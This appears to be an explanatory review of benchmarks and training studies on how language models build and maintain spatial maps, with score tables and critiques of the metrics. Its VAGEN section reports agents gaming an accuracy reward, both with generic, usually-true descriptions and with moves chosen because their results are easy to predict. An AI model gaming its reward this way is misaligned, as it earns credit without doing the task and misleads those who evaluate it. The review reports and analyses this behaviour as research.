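In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) score a model's list of objects separately from its record of where they are. Their benchmark, MentalMap, released in May 2026, describes 100 simulated homes in eight languages and in a structured text format. In its final level, a model writes a JSON record of the objects and the container each one is in. For some items, the model must write the record as it would be after an action or an imagined change.

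All thirteen models listed objects better than they placed them. The figures below are F1 scores for the English descriptions, as percentages:

| Model | Objects | Placements |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| GPT-4o | 96.8 | 88.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99.1 | 78.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.1 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4 | 53.1 |

Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which counts a placement as correct only if the object and the container are both right. As a rough guide, a model that got each right 87% of the time, independently, would get both right 76% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B's 53% is far below that, so it must often have put an existing object into an existing container that was the wrong one.

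The overall score for a record combines five parts:

```
score = 0.05 × valid JSON
      + 0.05 × every linked object is on the list
      + 0.20 × object F1
      + 0.55 × placement F1
      + 0.15 × share of links with the right label
```

Under this formula, a model that lists every object but puts each in the wrong container still scores 0.45, because it loses only the placement part of the score. Pan and colleagues therefore also report a strict pass, which requires an overall score of at least 0.90, a placement F1 of at least 0.85 and at least 90% correct labels. Models can rank in opposite orders on the two measures. On records of imagined changes, Gemma-3-27B had a higher average F1 than Llama-3.1-8B (85% against 80%) but passed less often (46% against 57%).

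For the same homes, GPT-4o's overall score varied with the form of the description, from 99% for the structured text to 93% for English prose and 55% for Arabic. Apparently it could build the record almost perfectly when the facts were already laid out in a regular form, and much of its error came from extracting them from prose. Some of the drop in Arabic may come from the scorer, which uses lists of aliases to match object names across languages.

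These records contain no distances or directions, so a high score does not show that a model can build a spatial layout. GPT-4o passed only 32% of the English items that asked about directions and changes of viewpoint. At least three native speakers of each of the eight languages tried a sample of such items without paper, and they scored 0% in every language. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the limits of working memory. They predict that models would improve from about 14% to between 35% and 50% if they could keep notes, but they have not yet tested this. The zero scores could also mean that the questions were unclear or the marking too strict, especially as skipped questions counted as wrong.

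Asking a model to reason before it writes the record can make the record malformed. With a step-by-step prompt, eleven of the thirteen models produced valid JSON less often, and Mistral-7B's rate fell from 70% to 7%. The researchers think the reasoning text used up limited output space that the JSON needed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate of valid JSON instead rose slightly, and its score on the viewpoint questions rose by 32 points. A malformed record therefore doesn't reliably show what the model had worked out, and software that forces the output into the right format might recover some of these answers.

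### Practice in drawing

If constructing the layout is the weak step, training models to do it should help. Huang and colleagues tested this by training three versions of Qwen3-30B, an open model from 2025, on 4,000 examples. They trained one version to draw layouts from descriptions, one to describe layouts from drawings, and one to do both, but they trained none of them to answer questions.

The researchers then tested all three on TEXT2SPACE and on three older benchmarks that involve no drawings. StepGame asks for the direction between two objects after a chain of relations, task 19 of bAbI asks for a route between connected places, and SpartQA asks complicated questions about longer descriptions. The results, in percent, were:

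| Test | Before training | Drawing practice | Reading practice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing | 29.2 | 67.9 | 24.1 | 64.6 |
| Reading | 55.8 | 53.5 | 66.5 | 68.4 |
| Answers from text alone | 75.0 | 82.2 | 73.7 | 82.7 |
| Answers after drawing its own map | 66.6 | 79.1 | 70.2 | 83.1 |
| Answers from text and a supplied map | 83.7 | 84.9 | 87.2 | 86.2 |
| StepGame | 54.9 | 64.8 | 48.8 | 63.3 |
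| bAbI, task 19 | 17.8 | 34.8 | 28.5 | 38.4 |
| SpartQA | 26.5 | 69.8 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Drawing practice more than doubled the drawing score. It also raised the share of questions the model answered correctly from text alone by seven percentage points, although the model drew nothing in that test. Reading practice on the same layouts did not produce this gain, so exposure to the layouts alone cannot explain it. Huang and colleagues conclude that constructing layouts teaches the model to reason about space.

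The outside tests only partly support that conclusion. Drawing practice helped on all three, while reading practice lowered the StepGame score by six points. But reading practice raised the bAbI score by 11 points and the SpartQA score by 44, slightly more than drawing practice did. When either kind of practice more than doubles a low score, the cause may be simpler than a better understanding of space, such as familiarity with sentences about relations or with giving short answers. Testing a version trained on unrelated material in the same format would help separate these explanations.

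Better drawing also did not make it worthwhile to draw before answering. The version with drawing practice scored 79.1% when it drew first and 82.2% when it did not draw at all. Huang and colleagues write that accurate sketches now supported the model's reasoning, but drawing first still lowered the score by about three points, compared with more than eight before training. Only the version that practised both tasks did better with its own map, and its 0.4-point gain is too small to mean much.

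Drawing practice also lowered the model's score when it answered from a correct map without the text, from 83.2% to 78.6%. This suggests that its answers improved mainly because the training helped it handle descriptions, rather than because it had a better map to read. The experiment covers only one model, so others might respond differently.

### Rewarding accurate descriptions

Training by example requires a correct map for the model to imitate. In *VAGEN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead trained an agent by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task, receives a reward and becomes more likely to repeat what earned it. They used Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model that takes images and text. The agent searched for objects in simulated rooms, controlled a robot arm, wrote code to reproduce pictures and played two grid games, including Sokoban, in which a player pushes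 boxes onto targets.

At each turn the agent sees an image, describes the current state, reasons about what to do, predicts the next state and chooses an action. In the first round of experiments, published in October 2025, the agent earned rewards for finishing the task and for following this format, but nobody checked whether its descriptions were true. It averaged 0.76 across the five tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents that could reason in any format averaged 0.67, agents that only named an action averaged 0.28, and the untrained model averaged 0.21.

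Both parts of the format seem to matter. With descriptions but no predictions, the average was 0.56, and the agent failed every robot-arm task. With predictions but no descriptions, the average was 0.68, and the Sokoban score dropped from 0.61 to 0.41.

The best form for the description depended on the task. In Sokoban, the agent scored 0.61 when it described the state in ordinary sentences, 0.49 when it drew a grid of symbols and 0.28 when it wrote coordinates. Wang and colleagues think the model had too little experience with symbol grids and could not locate objects in the image precisely enough to give good coordinates. In the robot arm task, where the prompt already listed object positions, the agent scored slightly higher with coordinates than with sentences.

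The second round added a reward for accurate descriptions. The simulator provides the true state as text, such as the positions of the player, boxes and targets in Sokoban. Another language model either judges directly whether the agent's description matches the true state, or extracts the stated positions so that a program can compare them with the true ones, for example by F1 score. The researchers had first tried CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, but it was not sensitive enough to small spatial differences.

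The reward for each turn is:

```
reward = 0.5 × match(description, current state)
       + 0.5 × match(prediction, next state)
       + reward for the format
       + reward for the task
```

If a Sokoban agent correctly describes the room but predicts that a box blocked by a wall will move, it earns 0.5 for the description and nothing for the prediction. The picture-copying task has no changing world to predict, so the researchers didn't use the accuracy reward for that task.

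They also changed how the training assigns credit. The earlier method added up the rewards at the end of an attempt, so an accurate description on the second turn received no credit of its own. The new method first estimates how much better or worse each turn went than expected, then uses that estimate to assign credit to the words the agent wrote in that turn.

Together, the two changes raised the average from 0.76 to 0.82. Most of the gain came from Sokoban, where the score rose from 0.61 to 0.79, while no other task gained more than 0.06. The final comparison does not separate their effects, but the researchers also tracked each change alone during training. The accuracy reward consistently improved success, whereas the new way of assigning credit gave large but unreliable gains.

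GPT-5, from 2025, averaged 0.75 on the same tasks without any training on them, so the small model's lead shows the value of practising these particular tasks. The scores measure success at the tasks, not how much more accurate the agent's descriptions became.

Wang and colleagues also report that some agents learned to write general descriptions that met the judge's criteria but contained little about the particular state. This was most noticeable with the new way of assigning credit, which made the agents better at collecting rewards of every kind. In Sokoban, for instance, an agent could write at almost every turn that a box is not yet on its target and that the player must get behind it. This is usually true, so a judge that only checks for false statements would accept it.

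Extracting positions should make the accuracy reward harder to game, because a vague sentence contains few positions and would have low recall. This still depends on the judge extracting the positions correctly. Repetitive wording alone does not prove that an agent is gaming the reward, since agents also settled into short, fixed phrases when they trained without it.

An agent can earn the prediction half of the reward by choosing moves whose results are easy to predict. A Sokoban player who walks into a wall stays in place, so a copy of the current description is a perfect prediction. This trick is less attractive because finishing a task can earn up to 10 points, while accuracy earns at most 1 point per turn. An agent also earns the same points for an accurate description whether or not it uses that description to choose its move.

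## Agreement checks that need no answer key

Someone who asks a chatbot to plan a route or arrange a room usually has no record of the true state, but can still compare two things the model has written about the same fact. If the model's map shows the sofa to the left of the lamp and its answer puts the sofa to the right, at least one of them is wrong.

An *agreement check* raises an alarm when two such outputs conflict. It doesn't show which output is wrong, and it misses any mistake that both share, as when a model answers every question from a mirror image of the room. Its usefulness depends on how many of the wrong answers trigger an alarm and how many alarms occur when the answer is right.

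### Comparing an answer with a drawing

Huang and colleagues ran this check on their TEXT2SPACE layouts. In the earlier example, the question was where C lies horizontally relative to D. Suppose the model correctly answers "left", but its drawing has C in the wrong place:

```
correct layout    model's drawing
A . .             A . .
. B D             . B D
. C .             . . C
```

A program takes the two letters from the question, looks up their columns in the model's drawing and finds that they share a column. This contradicts the model's answer, so the program flags the conflict. In this case the answer is right and only the drawing is wrong. The program uses neither the correct layout nor the correct answer.

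The check covers only the two objects in the question, so it would have missed the error if the model had misplaced A instead. Some agreement is also due to chance, because about two-thirds of the test questions ask only about the horizontal or only about the vertical direction. These questions have only three possible answers, so two unrelated guesses will often match.

In one version of the test, the models gave their answer first and then the drawing, in a single response. Qwen3-30B answered 71.1% of the questions correctly. Its answer agreed with its drawing in 46.1% of cases, and it was right in 88.5% of those. These three figures determine the rest. Per 1,000 questions, they give:

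| | Answer right | Answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with drawing | 408 | 53 | 461 |
| Disagrees with drawing | 303 | 236 | 539 |
| Total | 711 | 289 | 1,000 |

Disagreement catches about 82% of the errors (236 of 289), but about 56% of the answers it flags are correct (303 of 539). It flags about 54% of the questions, so flagging the same number at random would catch about 54% of the errors.

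The next table applies the same arithmetic to the other models. The first three columns of figures come from Huang and colleagues, and the last two are calculated from those three. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Right answers | Agreement with drawing | Right when they agree | Right when they disagree (derived) | Errors caught (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6 | 23.0 | 65.2 | 37 | 86 |
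| Llama-3-70B | 71.1 | 65.2 | 87.6 | 40 | 72 |
| Qwen3-30B | 71.1 | 46.1 | 88.5 | 56 | 82 |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.2 | 67.8 | 95.0 | 61 | 79 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.3 | 75.9 | 97.0 | 86 | 60 |
| Qwen3-30B after drawing practice | 82.5 | 73.2 | 97.5 | 42 | 90 |

GPT-OSS-20B's answers are far more accurate than its drawings. Most of the answers that the check flags are correct. About one in seven is wrong, compared with one in eighteen of all its answers. The check also misses about 40% of the wrong answers. It becomes less useful as a model's answers improve faster than its drawings, because a larger share of its flags come from bad drawings rather than wrong answers.

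The last row shows the reverse. After Qwen3-30B practised drawing, the alarm went off half as often and caught more of the errors.

Huang and colleagues suggest using agreement to judge reliability without an answer key. For every model in the table, answers that agreed with the drawing were right more often than those that didn't. Easy layouts probably account for some of this difference.

### Agreement that the prompt produces

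The models were instructed to make the drawing match the answer, so some of the agreement may only reflect that instruction. The problem is worse when the answer comes second. When Qwen3-30B drew first and answered in the same response, the two agreed in 46.3% of cases, and 82.5% of the agreeing answers were right. In another version, it drew in one turn and was then asked to answer from its drawing. Agreement rose to 58.6%, but only 75.7% of the agreeing answers were right.

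The drawings had not improved, so agreement probably rose because the answers followed flawed drawings more often. Per 1,000 questions, wrong answers that agreed with the drawing rose from 81 to 142, and the share of errors that the check caught fell from about 76% to 54%. The other four models also showed more agreement and lower accuracy among the agreeing answers.

Huang and colleagues scored agreement only when the model could see its first output while producing the second. A fairer check would ask for the answer and the drawing in separate conversations, so that neither could influence the other.

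### Asking for one fact in several ways

Another agreement check needs no drawing. In *LASAR*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that follows directions through simulated houses and answers questions on the way. The agent never writes out what they call its cognitive map, a set of numbers inside the system. But their consistency test uses only the agent's answers, so it works for any model.

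The researchers group questions that ask for the same fact and have the same correct answer. One group might ask whether the sofa is to the left of the lamp and whether the lamp is to the right of the sofa. Another might ask for the colour of a vase while the agent is looking at it, and again after the agent has moved on. The score is the share of question pairs within these groups that get identical answers:

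```
consistency = pairs with identical answers / all pairs
```

If a group has three questions and the agent answers "yes", "yes" and "no", one pair out of three matches. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct. These are some of the results, in percent:

| System | Right answers | Consistent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LASAR | 65.3 | 75.8 |
| LASAR without its map component | 62.1 | 58.2 |
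| Uni-NaVid | 42.5 | 66.2 |
| NavCoT | 40.3 | 60.5 |
| NavCoT after training on such questions | 48.2 | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 55.2 | 22.4 |

LASAR does best on both measures. Removing its map component lowers consistency by 18 points but accuracy by only 3, so the component seems to help mainly with consistency. LASAR's training may explain part of this consistency, because it rewards similar internal states for equivalent questions with the same answer, which is close to what the consistency score measures.

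The other systems, from 2024 and 2025, show that consistency and accuracy can differ widely. Uni-NaVid, a navigation agent, gave matching answers to two-thirds of the pairs, although fewer than half of its answers were right. If it was as accurate on these pairs as on the whole test, both answers were right in at most 42.5% of them, so it must have given matching wrong answers in at least 24%. Training on such questions made NavCoT, another navigation agent, more accurate but cut its consistency by more than half.

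GPT-4o's score is suspiciously low, because both answers would have been right in about 30% of the pairs even if it had answered every question independently. One possible reason is that the scorer counts only identical answers, so "red" and "dark red" would not match.

### Questions with opposite answers

An agent that always says "yes" gets a perfect score on the sofa and lamp pair, because both questions have the same correct answer. Models can have this kind of bias. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 answered "yes" to 78% of the questions about left and right, although the correct answers were evenly split.

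Pairs of questions with opposite correct answers can expose a model's habit of giving the same answer regardless of the question. In *Who Is Left of Whom?*, Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026) asked about the position of one object relative to another, such as left or right, then swapped the two objects in the question. Two small language models almost always answered "left" or "above", so they got half of the single questions right but never both questions in a pair. Song and colleagues used an answer key to compute this score, but checking whether the answer changes after the swap doesn't require one. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that chatbot-style models that take images rarely changed their verdict on a statement when "left" was replaced with "right".

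Newer models do much better on such pairs but still contradict themselves. In *Seeking in Space*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had models explore real rooms through photographs and then answer linked questions. In some pairs, the model had to imagine standing at one object and facing another, then standing at the second and facing the first. Anything on the left in the first view must be on the right in the second. Claude Opus 5.5 contradicted itself in 15% of these pairs, GPT-6.1 Sol in 18% and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 37%.

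When the researchers supplied all the views needed, the contradiction rates for Opus and Sol fell to 4% and 2%. Many of their earlier contradictions therefore probably arose because the models had not found the evidence or no longer had access to it. Fewer probably came from errors in working out what a viewpoint would show.

Opus got 28% of all questions of this type wrong. If the linked pairs were typical, at least 28% of them contained a wrong answer, so contradictions exposed at most slightly more than half of those faulty pairs. This estimate is rough because there were only 53 pairs.

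The check's limits are clearer in the distance questions, which required two distance estimates and then a judgment of which object was closer. Opus's answers never contradicted each other, but its distance estimates scored only 54% for accuracy. A model that overestimates every distance by half can still identify the closer object correctly.

### Tables that give every fact twice

A table can be checked against itself if it gives each fact in both directions. Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked five models to write such tables for 360 stories. For each pair of events, the table had to give the relation of the first to the second (such as before, during or overlapping) and of the second to the first. If the table puts the interview after the job application, it should also put the application before the interview.

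The models varied widely, with contradictions in 0.3% to 37.6% of the pairs. But fewer contradictions did not reliably mean more correct entries. When the researchers replaced each table with the most similar one they could find that had no contradictions, the accuracy of the entries that the model had filled in barely changed. A typical mistake was to put one event before another when the two overlapped. If the table lists A as before B and B as after A, both entries are wrong but they don't contradict each other.

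A similar check exposed mistakes in the answer key. The researchers had written its 360 tables themselves, and 32 of them contained relations that could not all be true.

### SpatialText and global consistency

*SpatialText* (Jiang, Qin and Li, 2026) includes a task in which a model reads a description of a room and judges whether the description contradicts itself. This tests how well the model checks text it did not write, and marking the answers requires an answer key. There is no separate score for this task because the researchers combine it with others, such as route planning and questions about imagined changes. DeepSeek V3.2, a large open model from 2025, got 77% of the combined set right, compared with 36% for Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023.

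Jiang and colleagues also conclude that models struggle with global consistency, meaning they handle individual relations but fail to combine them into one layout. Their main evidence is that models often did worse when a description fully determined the layout than when it left gaps. Seven models were tested on both kinds of description in two and three dimensions, giving 14 comparisons. On questions about the relation between two objects, models scored lower with the complete description in 11 of the 14. Across all question types, they scored lower with it in only 6.

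The incomplete descriptions may also have made some questions easier, since the right answer could be that the relation can't be determined. The test doesn't compare a model's answers with one another, so it provides only indirect evidence about consistency.

### One mistake, repeated

Jiang and colleagues found a mistake that agreement checks could easily miss. When a description had a person lying on their back with their head to the north, models often confused left and right, apparently because "left" and "west" tend to appear together in text. The person's left hand points east. A model that makes this mistake would probably put the left hand in the west and the right hand in the east. These answers are consistent with each other because they are opposite, but both are wrong.

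Any agreement check on a single model can miss errors that the outputs share. The outputs come from the same model and usually from the same prompt, so a false belief or a misread sentence can affect all of them. Asking again helps only if the model's mistakes vary.

Agreement checks can miss many errors. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 several versions of each of 800 finance questions, with changes such as rewording, translation and shuffled answer options. About 60% of the wrong answers came with high agreement across the versions, so an agreement check would have missed them. In 78% of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer every time. Low agreement was still a useful warning, since by the researchers' counts about 34% of the low-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 6% of the others.

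Written reasoning can make a model's mistakes more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested Qwen3 models from 2025, which can answer with or without written reasoning. Each model answered every problem eight times, and Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would match. On 500 maths problems, reasoning raised this chance from 30% to 49% for the larger model. The chance rose in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five sets of problems. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so the number of unnoticed errors did not necessarily increase.

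These studies use finance, maths and science questions, and the rates for maps may differ, but they give little reason to choose a model because it agrees with itself. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) even found that, on medical questions, when two models had equal benchmark scores, the more consistent one tended to be more prone to mistakes.

A second model provides a more independent check, but two models can still share many errors. On the finance questions that both models answered, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared 159 high-agreement errors, compared with about 45 expected if their errors had been unrelated.

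## Asking for the map again and again during exploration

An agreement check shows that a model has contradicted itself, but not when the mistake arose. An experimenter who knows the true state can find out when by asking an exploring agent for its map after every step and checking whether each wrong entry was right earlier.

In *Theory of Space*, published in February 2026, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly ask an agent for its map while it explores a simulated home. Each home has three connected rooms, each six squares by six with four objects in it. The agent starts at a random position and knows only the number of rooms and the names of the 12 objects. It can walk to an object in view, turn, or look at the 90-degree field in front of it. It has up to 20 steps and decides when to stop.

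The same 100 homes come in two versions. When the agent looks around in the text version, it gets rough descriptions, such as a chair being near and to the front left. In the image version, it gets a picture, and it also has reference pictures that show what one unit of distance looks like and which side of each object is the front. Comparing the two versions helps separate trouble with seeing from trouble with keeping track of the layout.

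After each step the model writes two maps in JSON. The *global map* covers every object seen so far, with coordinates measured from the starting point. The *local map* covers only what is in view, measured from where the agent now stands. Suppose the agent has walked to [2,3], faces east and sees a lamp two squares ahead:

```
local map     lamp [0,2]     two squares straight ahead
global map    lamp [4,3]     two squares east of [2,3]
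```

The researchers score five things. *Perception* compares the local map with the true state, counting only objects seen for the first time at that step. *Local-global fit* compares the local and global maps from the same step with each other, without using the true state. *Self-location* compares the agent's position and facing, as implied by the global map, with the true ones. *Stability* checks whether the entry for each previously seen object is less accurate than it was one step before. *Final correctness* scores the last global map using the average of position, direction and facing scores described earlier.

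These are the results for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, two models from late 2025 that newer ones have since replaced. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | GPT-5.2, text | Gemini 3 Pro, text | GPT-5.2, images | Gemini 3 Pro, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception: position | 86.8 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 68.5 |
| Perception: facing | 100 | 99.9 | 33.5 | 43.8 |
| Local-global fit: position | 86.0 | 84.8 | 58.7 | 68.3 |
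| Self-location: position | 86.7 | 85.2 | 64.7 | 73.9 |
| Self-location: facing | 98.0 | 99.9 | 93.3 | 98.8 |
| Stability: position | 67.6 | 67.7 | 56.4 | 62.0 |
| Stability: facing | 96.7 | 90.8 | 65.4 | 61.8 |
| Final map: position | 75.1 | 75.5 | 42.0 | 62.5 |
| Final map: facing | 91.0 | 92.5 | 20.2 | 32.2 |
| Final map: overall | 80.0 | 81.4 | 32.2 | 52.1 |

### Correct entries that later go wrong

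A stability of 68% means that in about a third of checks, the model's new entry for an object was further from the truth than its previous one, even though the object hadn't moved. The agent might place the lamp at [4,3] while looking at it, then write [5,3] four steps later from the next room. Both maps would pass an internal check, but a record check could catch the change because the agent has seen nothing new that would justify it.

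Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models often overwrite correct entries with wrong ones, so errors in the final map come from faulty updates as well as misperception. Their clearest case is GPT-5.2 in the image version, which scored 72% for the positions of newly seen objects but only 42% for positions on the final map.

Overwriting probably explains only part of that drop. The local map is relative to the agent's position, so an agent that misjudges its position can describe an object correctly and still put it in the wrong place on the global map. The positional score also falls when an object is missing, and GPT-5.2 tended to rush to each new door and leave rooms only partly explored. For Gemini 3 Pro, the corresponding drop was only six points.

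The stability score also needs a baseline. A model that copied its old entries unchanged would score 100%, while one that guessed every position anew, with the same typical error each time, would score about 50%, or somewhat higher if some guesses repeat. The positional scores of 56% and 62% in the image version are not far above that, so they could come from a model that re-estimates the whole layout at each step, with no tendency for errors to grow. The score also counts an entry that worsens by one square the same as one that moves into another room. Gemini 3 Pro's map as a whole kept improving as the model explored, even while individual entries got worse.

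The models' maps clearly change without justification, but the evidence that they steadily get worse is weaker. Software could prevent the unjustified changes by freezing each entry until the agent sees the object again, but this would also freeze wrong entries.

### Moving the furniture

A map entry should change when the object it describes has changed. In a further test, the experimenters let the agent finish exploring, then secretly moved or turned four objects. The agent kept its memory of the first visit, explored again and had to report what was different.

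To measure whether the old map held back the new one, the researchers define *belief inertia*. For an object that has moved, they take two arrows that both start at its new true position. One points to the old entry on the map, and the other to the new entry. If the arrows point the same way, the remaining error lies in the direction of the old position. The score then shrinks the further the new entry is from the old one:

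```
v = old entry − new true position
e = new entry − new true position

inertia = cos(angle between e and v) × exp(−|new entry − old entry|² / 2σ²)
```

Here σ is the model's typical positional error on objects that did not move. If the model has no bias towards the old position, the average score should be about zero.

Suppose the lamp was at [2,2], where the agent's map had it, and the experimenters move it to [6,2]. With σ equal to one square, possible new entries would score as follows:

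| New entry | Remaining error | Inertia |
|---|---|---|
| [2,2] | Entry unchanged | 1.00 |
| [3,2] | Three squares towards the old position | 0.61 |
| [5,2] | One square towards the old position | 0.01 |
| [6,4] | Two squares to the side | 0 |

The result depends heavily on σ. If σ were three squares, the entry [5,2] would score 0.61 instead of 0.01. Models locate objects less precisely in images, which makes σ larger, so the same lag can produce a higher inertia score with images than with text. This may explain part of the difference between the two versions.

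For an object that has turned, the measure is simpler. It is the share of turned objects whose facing on the map is the same as before. The results, in percent, were:

| Measure | GPT-5.2, text | Gemini 3 Pro, text | GPT-5.2, images | Gemini 3 Pro, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the moved objects (F1) | 98.4 | 98.8 | 68.0 | 82.5 |
| Finding the turned objects (F1) | 97.9 | 98.7 | 14.3 | 23.9 |
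| Inertia: position | 12.5 | 5.7 | 34.7 | 14.4 |
| Inertia: facing | 5.5 | 7.9 | 68.9 | 51.1 |

In text, both models detected nearly every change and seldom kept an outdated facing direction, but in images they kept it more than half the time. GPT-5.2 also took an average of six more steps after seeing the last changed object, which suggests it failed to detect when it was done.

Zhang and colleagues read the facing figures as a failure to overwrite old beliefs despite new visual evidence. The models do repeat themselves, since the figures are well above the 25% that random guessing among four directions would produce. But a model may repeat itself because it cannot tell which way an object faces. If it writes "north" whenever it is unsure, it will write "north" on both visits and score 100% for inertia, even if it isn't keeping an old belief. The perception scores make this plausible, since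 GPT-5.2 got the facing of newly seen objects right only a third of the time.

The measure can penalise a correct entry. For example, a chair might face north while the agent's first map has it facing east. If the experimenters then turn the chair to the east and the agent writes "east" again, the agent is right but is counted as showing inertia. A cleaner test would include only objects whose direction the agent recorded correctly the first time.

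### Text and images

After exploring, each agent answered nine kinds of question about the home, such as the direction from one object to another or what it would see from a given spot. GPT-5.2 scored 72% in the text version and 46% in the image version, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 82% and 57%. Three people who tried five homes in each version scored higher with images (96%) than with text (87%).

The models still did worse with images than with text when they didn't have to choose where to look. The researchers gave them the observations of a scripted explorer that covers the home systematically. GPT-5.2 then scored 90% in text and 57% in images, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 87% and 61%. Both models improved, but the gap widened slightly. Much of GPT-5.2's trouble in text therefore came from exploring badly, while most of its trouble in images remained.

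Exploring well also depends on knowing what is still unseen. The researchers gave the agent an empty floor plan marked with points and asked it to pick the ones it had not yet observed. Gemini 3 Pro achieved an F1 of 79% in text and 70% in images, compared with 65% and 54% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's lower scores may explain why its information gathering levelled off after a fast start.

The text version gives the model each object's name, its rough direction, and which way it faces where this can be determined. In the image version, the model must extract all of this from pixels, and if it gets an entry wrong at the start, carefully maintaining the map won't correct it.

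Newer models see better, but most of their errors on simple questions still come from visual perception. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Across all 18, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text and symbols. That share depends on how the questions were chosen. The test used questions that at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had failed at least once in four tries.

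Scores are lower on *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), also from November. It includes only questions about images that three people independently answered correctly, 2,876 in all. The best of eight models, GPT-6-Astra, solved 65.6% of them within three tries, and no model solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions. Su and colleagues removed questions that models had already mastered, so these figures overstate how often the models misread an ordinary picture. Neither test has models draw a map, but the results suggest that a map drawn from images still starts from less reliable information than one drawn from text. A miscount adds or omits objects before the model has placed anything on the map.

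### Map quality and task success

When Zhang and colleagues supplied a correct coordinate map before asking the questions, both models scored about 95% in both versions. As in the TEXT2SPACE experiments, the main difficulty was therefore building the map. Scores improved most in the image version, where the supplied map also listed the exact positions and facings that the models would otherwise have had to work out from pictures.

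The researchers then compared the quality of each model's own final map with its success on the questions. They had the model produce the map five times for each sample and averaged the scores to reduce the effect of any one bad map. The correlation (1 is a perfect positive relationship) was 0.42 for GPT-5.2 and 0.47 for Gemini 3 Pro in text, and 0.57 and 0.65 respectively in images.

Squaring these figures shows that map quality and task success share between 17% and 42% of their variation, so the map is a useful sign of trouble but a poor guide to any single answer. Zhang and colleagues treat it as a diagnostic signal rather than definitive evidence, and warn that correlation does not establish cause. An awkward layout, for instance, could lower both scores. They also think the written map leaves out some of what the model knows, because scores fell slightly when the model had to write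 the map before answering.

### Asking for single facts

A full map is hard to write, and some of its errors may come from the format. In *HalluWorld* (May 2026), Liu, Gangal and colleagues instead ask the model separate questions about the situation. They define a hallucination as a claim that is false in a *reference world*, a complete record of the true state, the history and the rules. The experimenters control what the model can observe and which source takes priority when two disagree. In the grid games, the agent's own observations outrank anything written on a sign.

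The grid games have 33 levels and 839 questions. Perception questions ask about the current view, while memory questions require the model to combine several earlier observations. Causal questions ask what will happen next, such as which squares a flood will have covered by a given step. These are the error rates, in percent, of two models from 2024 and two from 2026:

| Model | Perception | Memory | Causal | All questions |
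|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.9 | 39.0 | 30.9 | 28.1 |
| GPT-4o | 10.0 | 17.2 | 29.0 | 12.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 20.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | 5.9 | 25.3 | 5.0 |

Every observation here is text, and newer models almost never misread the current one. They also remember much better, but GPT-5.5 still got a quarter of the causal questions wrong, only slightly fewer than GPT-4o.

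More reasoning did not help in the grid games. GPT-5.5 made errors on 4.8% of questions with reasoning switched off and 5.0% at the medium setting, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's causal errors rose from 20% to 24% when it reasoned. Reasoning helped a lot in chess, where the models had to count captures over 25 to 88 moves without seeing a board. GPT-5.5 made no errors with reasoning and was wrong 85% of the time without it. GPT-4o was wrong 92% of the time. The written reasoning probably served as memory for the running count.

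Both models also made more errors when they received the observation as a grid of characters rather than a list of objects. GPT-4o-mini made errors on 40% of questions with the grid and 19% with the list, and GPT-5.5 on 3% and 1%.

Some levels contain written notices, which can mislead a model the way an outdated map can. In one level, a river carries objects east at a steady rate, while a notice board shows where they were at the start. Models often relied on the notice instead of working out where the objects had drifted. Liu and colleagues conclude that models consistently trust written statements over direct observation.

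"Consistently" is too strong for one of their main comparisons, in which the notice was accurate. Only five of the fifteen model versions tested did worse with the notice, while eight did better. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the five, with an error rate of 42% with the notice and 28% without it.

### Questions along the way

The researchers also questioned the models during journeys. GPT-5.4-mini chose all the moves so that the journeys were identical for every tested model. Each tested model received the moves and observations as a running conversation, with questions in between. In the comparison condition, it saw the same situations without that conversation. The test therefore measures the effect of a long conversation history, not of having to choose moves.

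| Model | Errors without the journey | Errors during the journey | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.8% | 39.5% | −0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 40.2% | 38.9% | −1.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 37.2% | 40.1% | +2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.7% | 36.8% | +1.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 27.4% | −13.2 |

A model's age predicts little about whether the journey helps it. GPT-5.5 did much better with the journey, but the other two 2026 models in the table did slightly worse, and the two from 2024 hardly changed. Across all 12 models, five made reliably fewer errors during the journey and none made reliably more. Without the journey, GPT-5.5 did no better than GPT-4o, which it had beaten by a wide margin in the main test, so its advantage evidently depends on how it receives the information.

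Strong and weak models differ more sharply on memory questions. The journey lowered GPT-5.5's errors on these questions by 10 points, but raised GPT-4o-mini's by 6 and those of the open model DeepSeek-V3 by 10.

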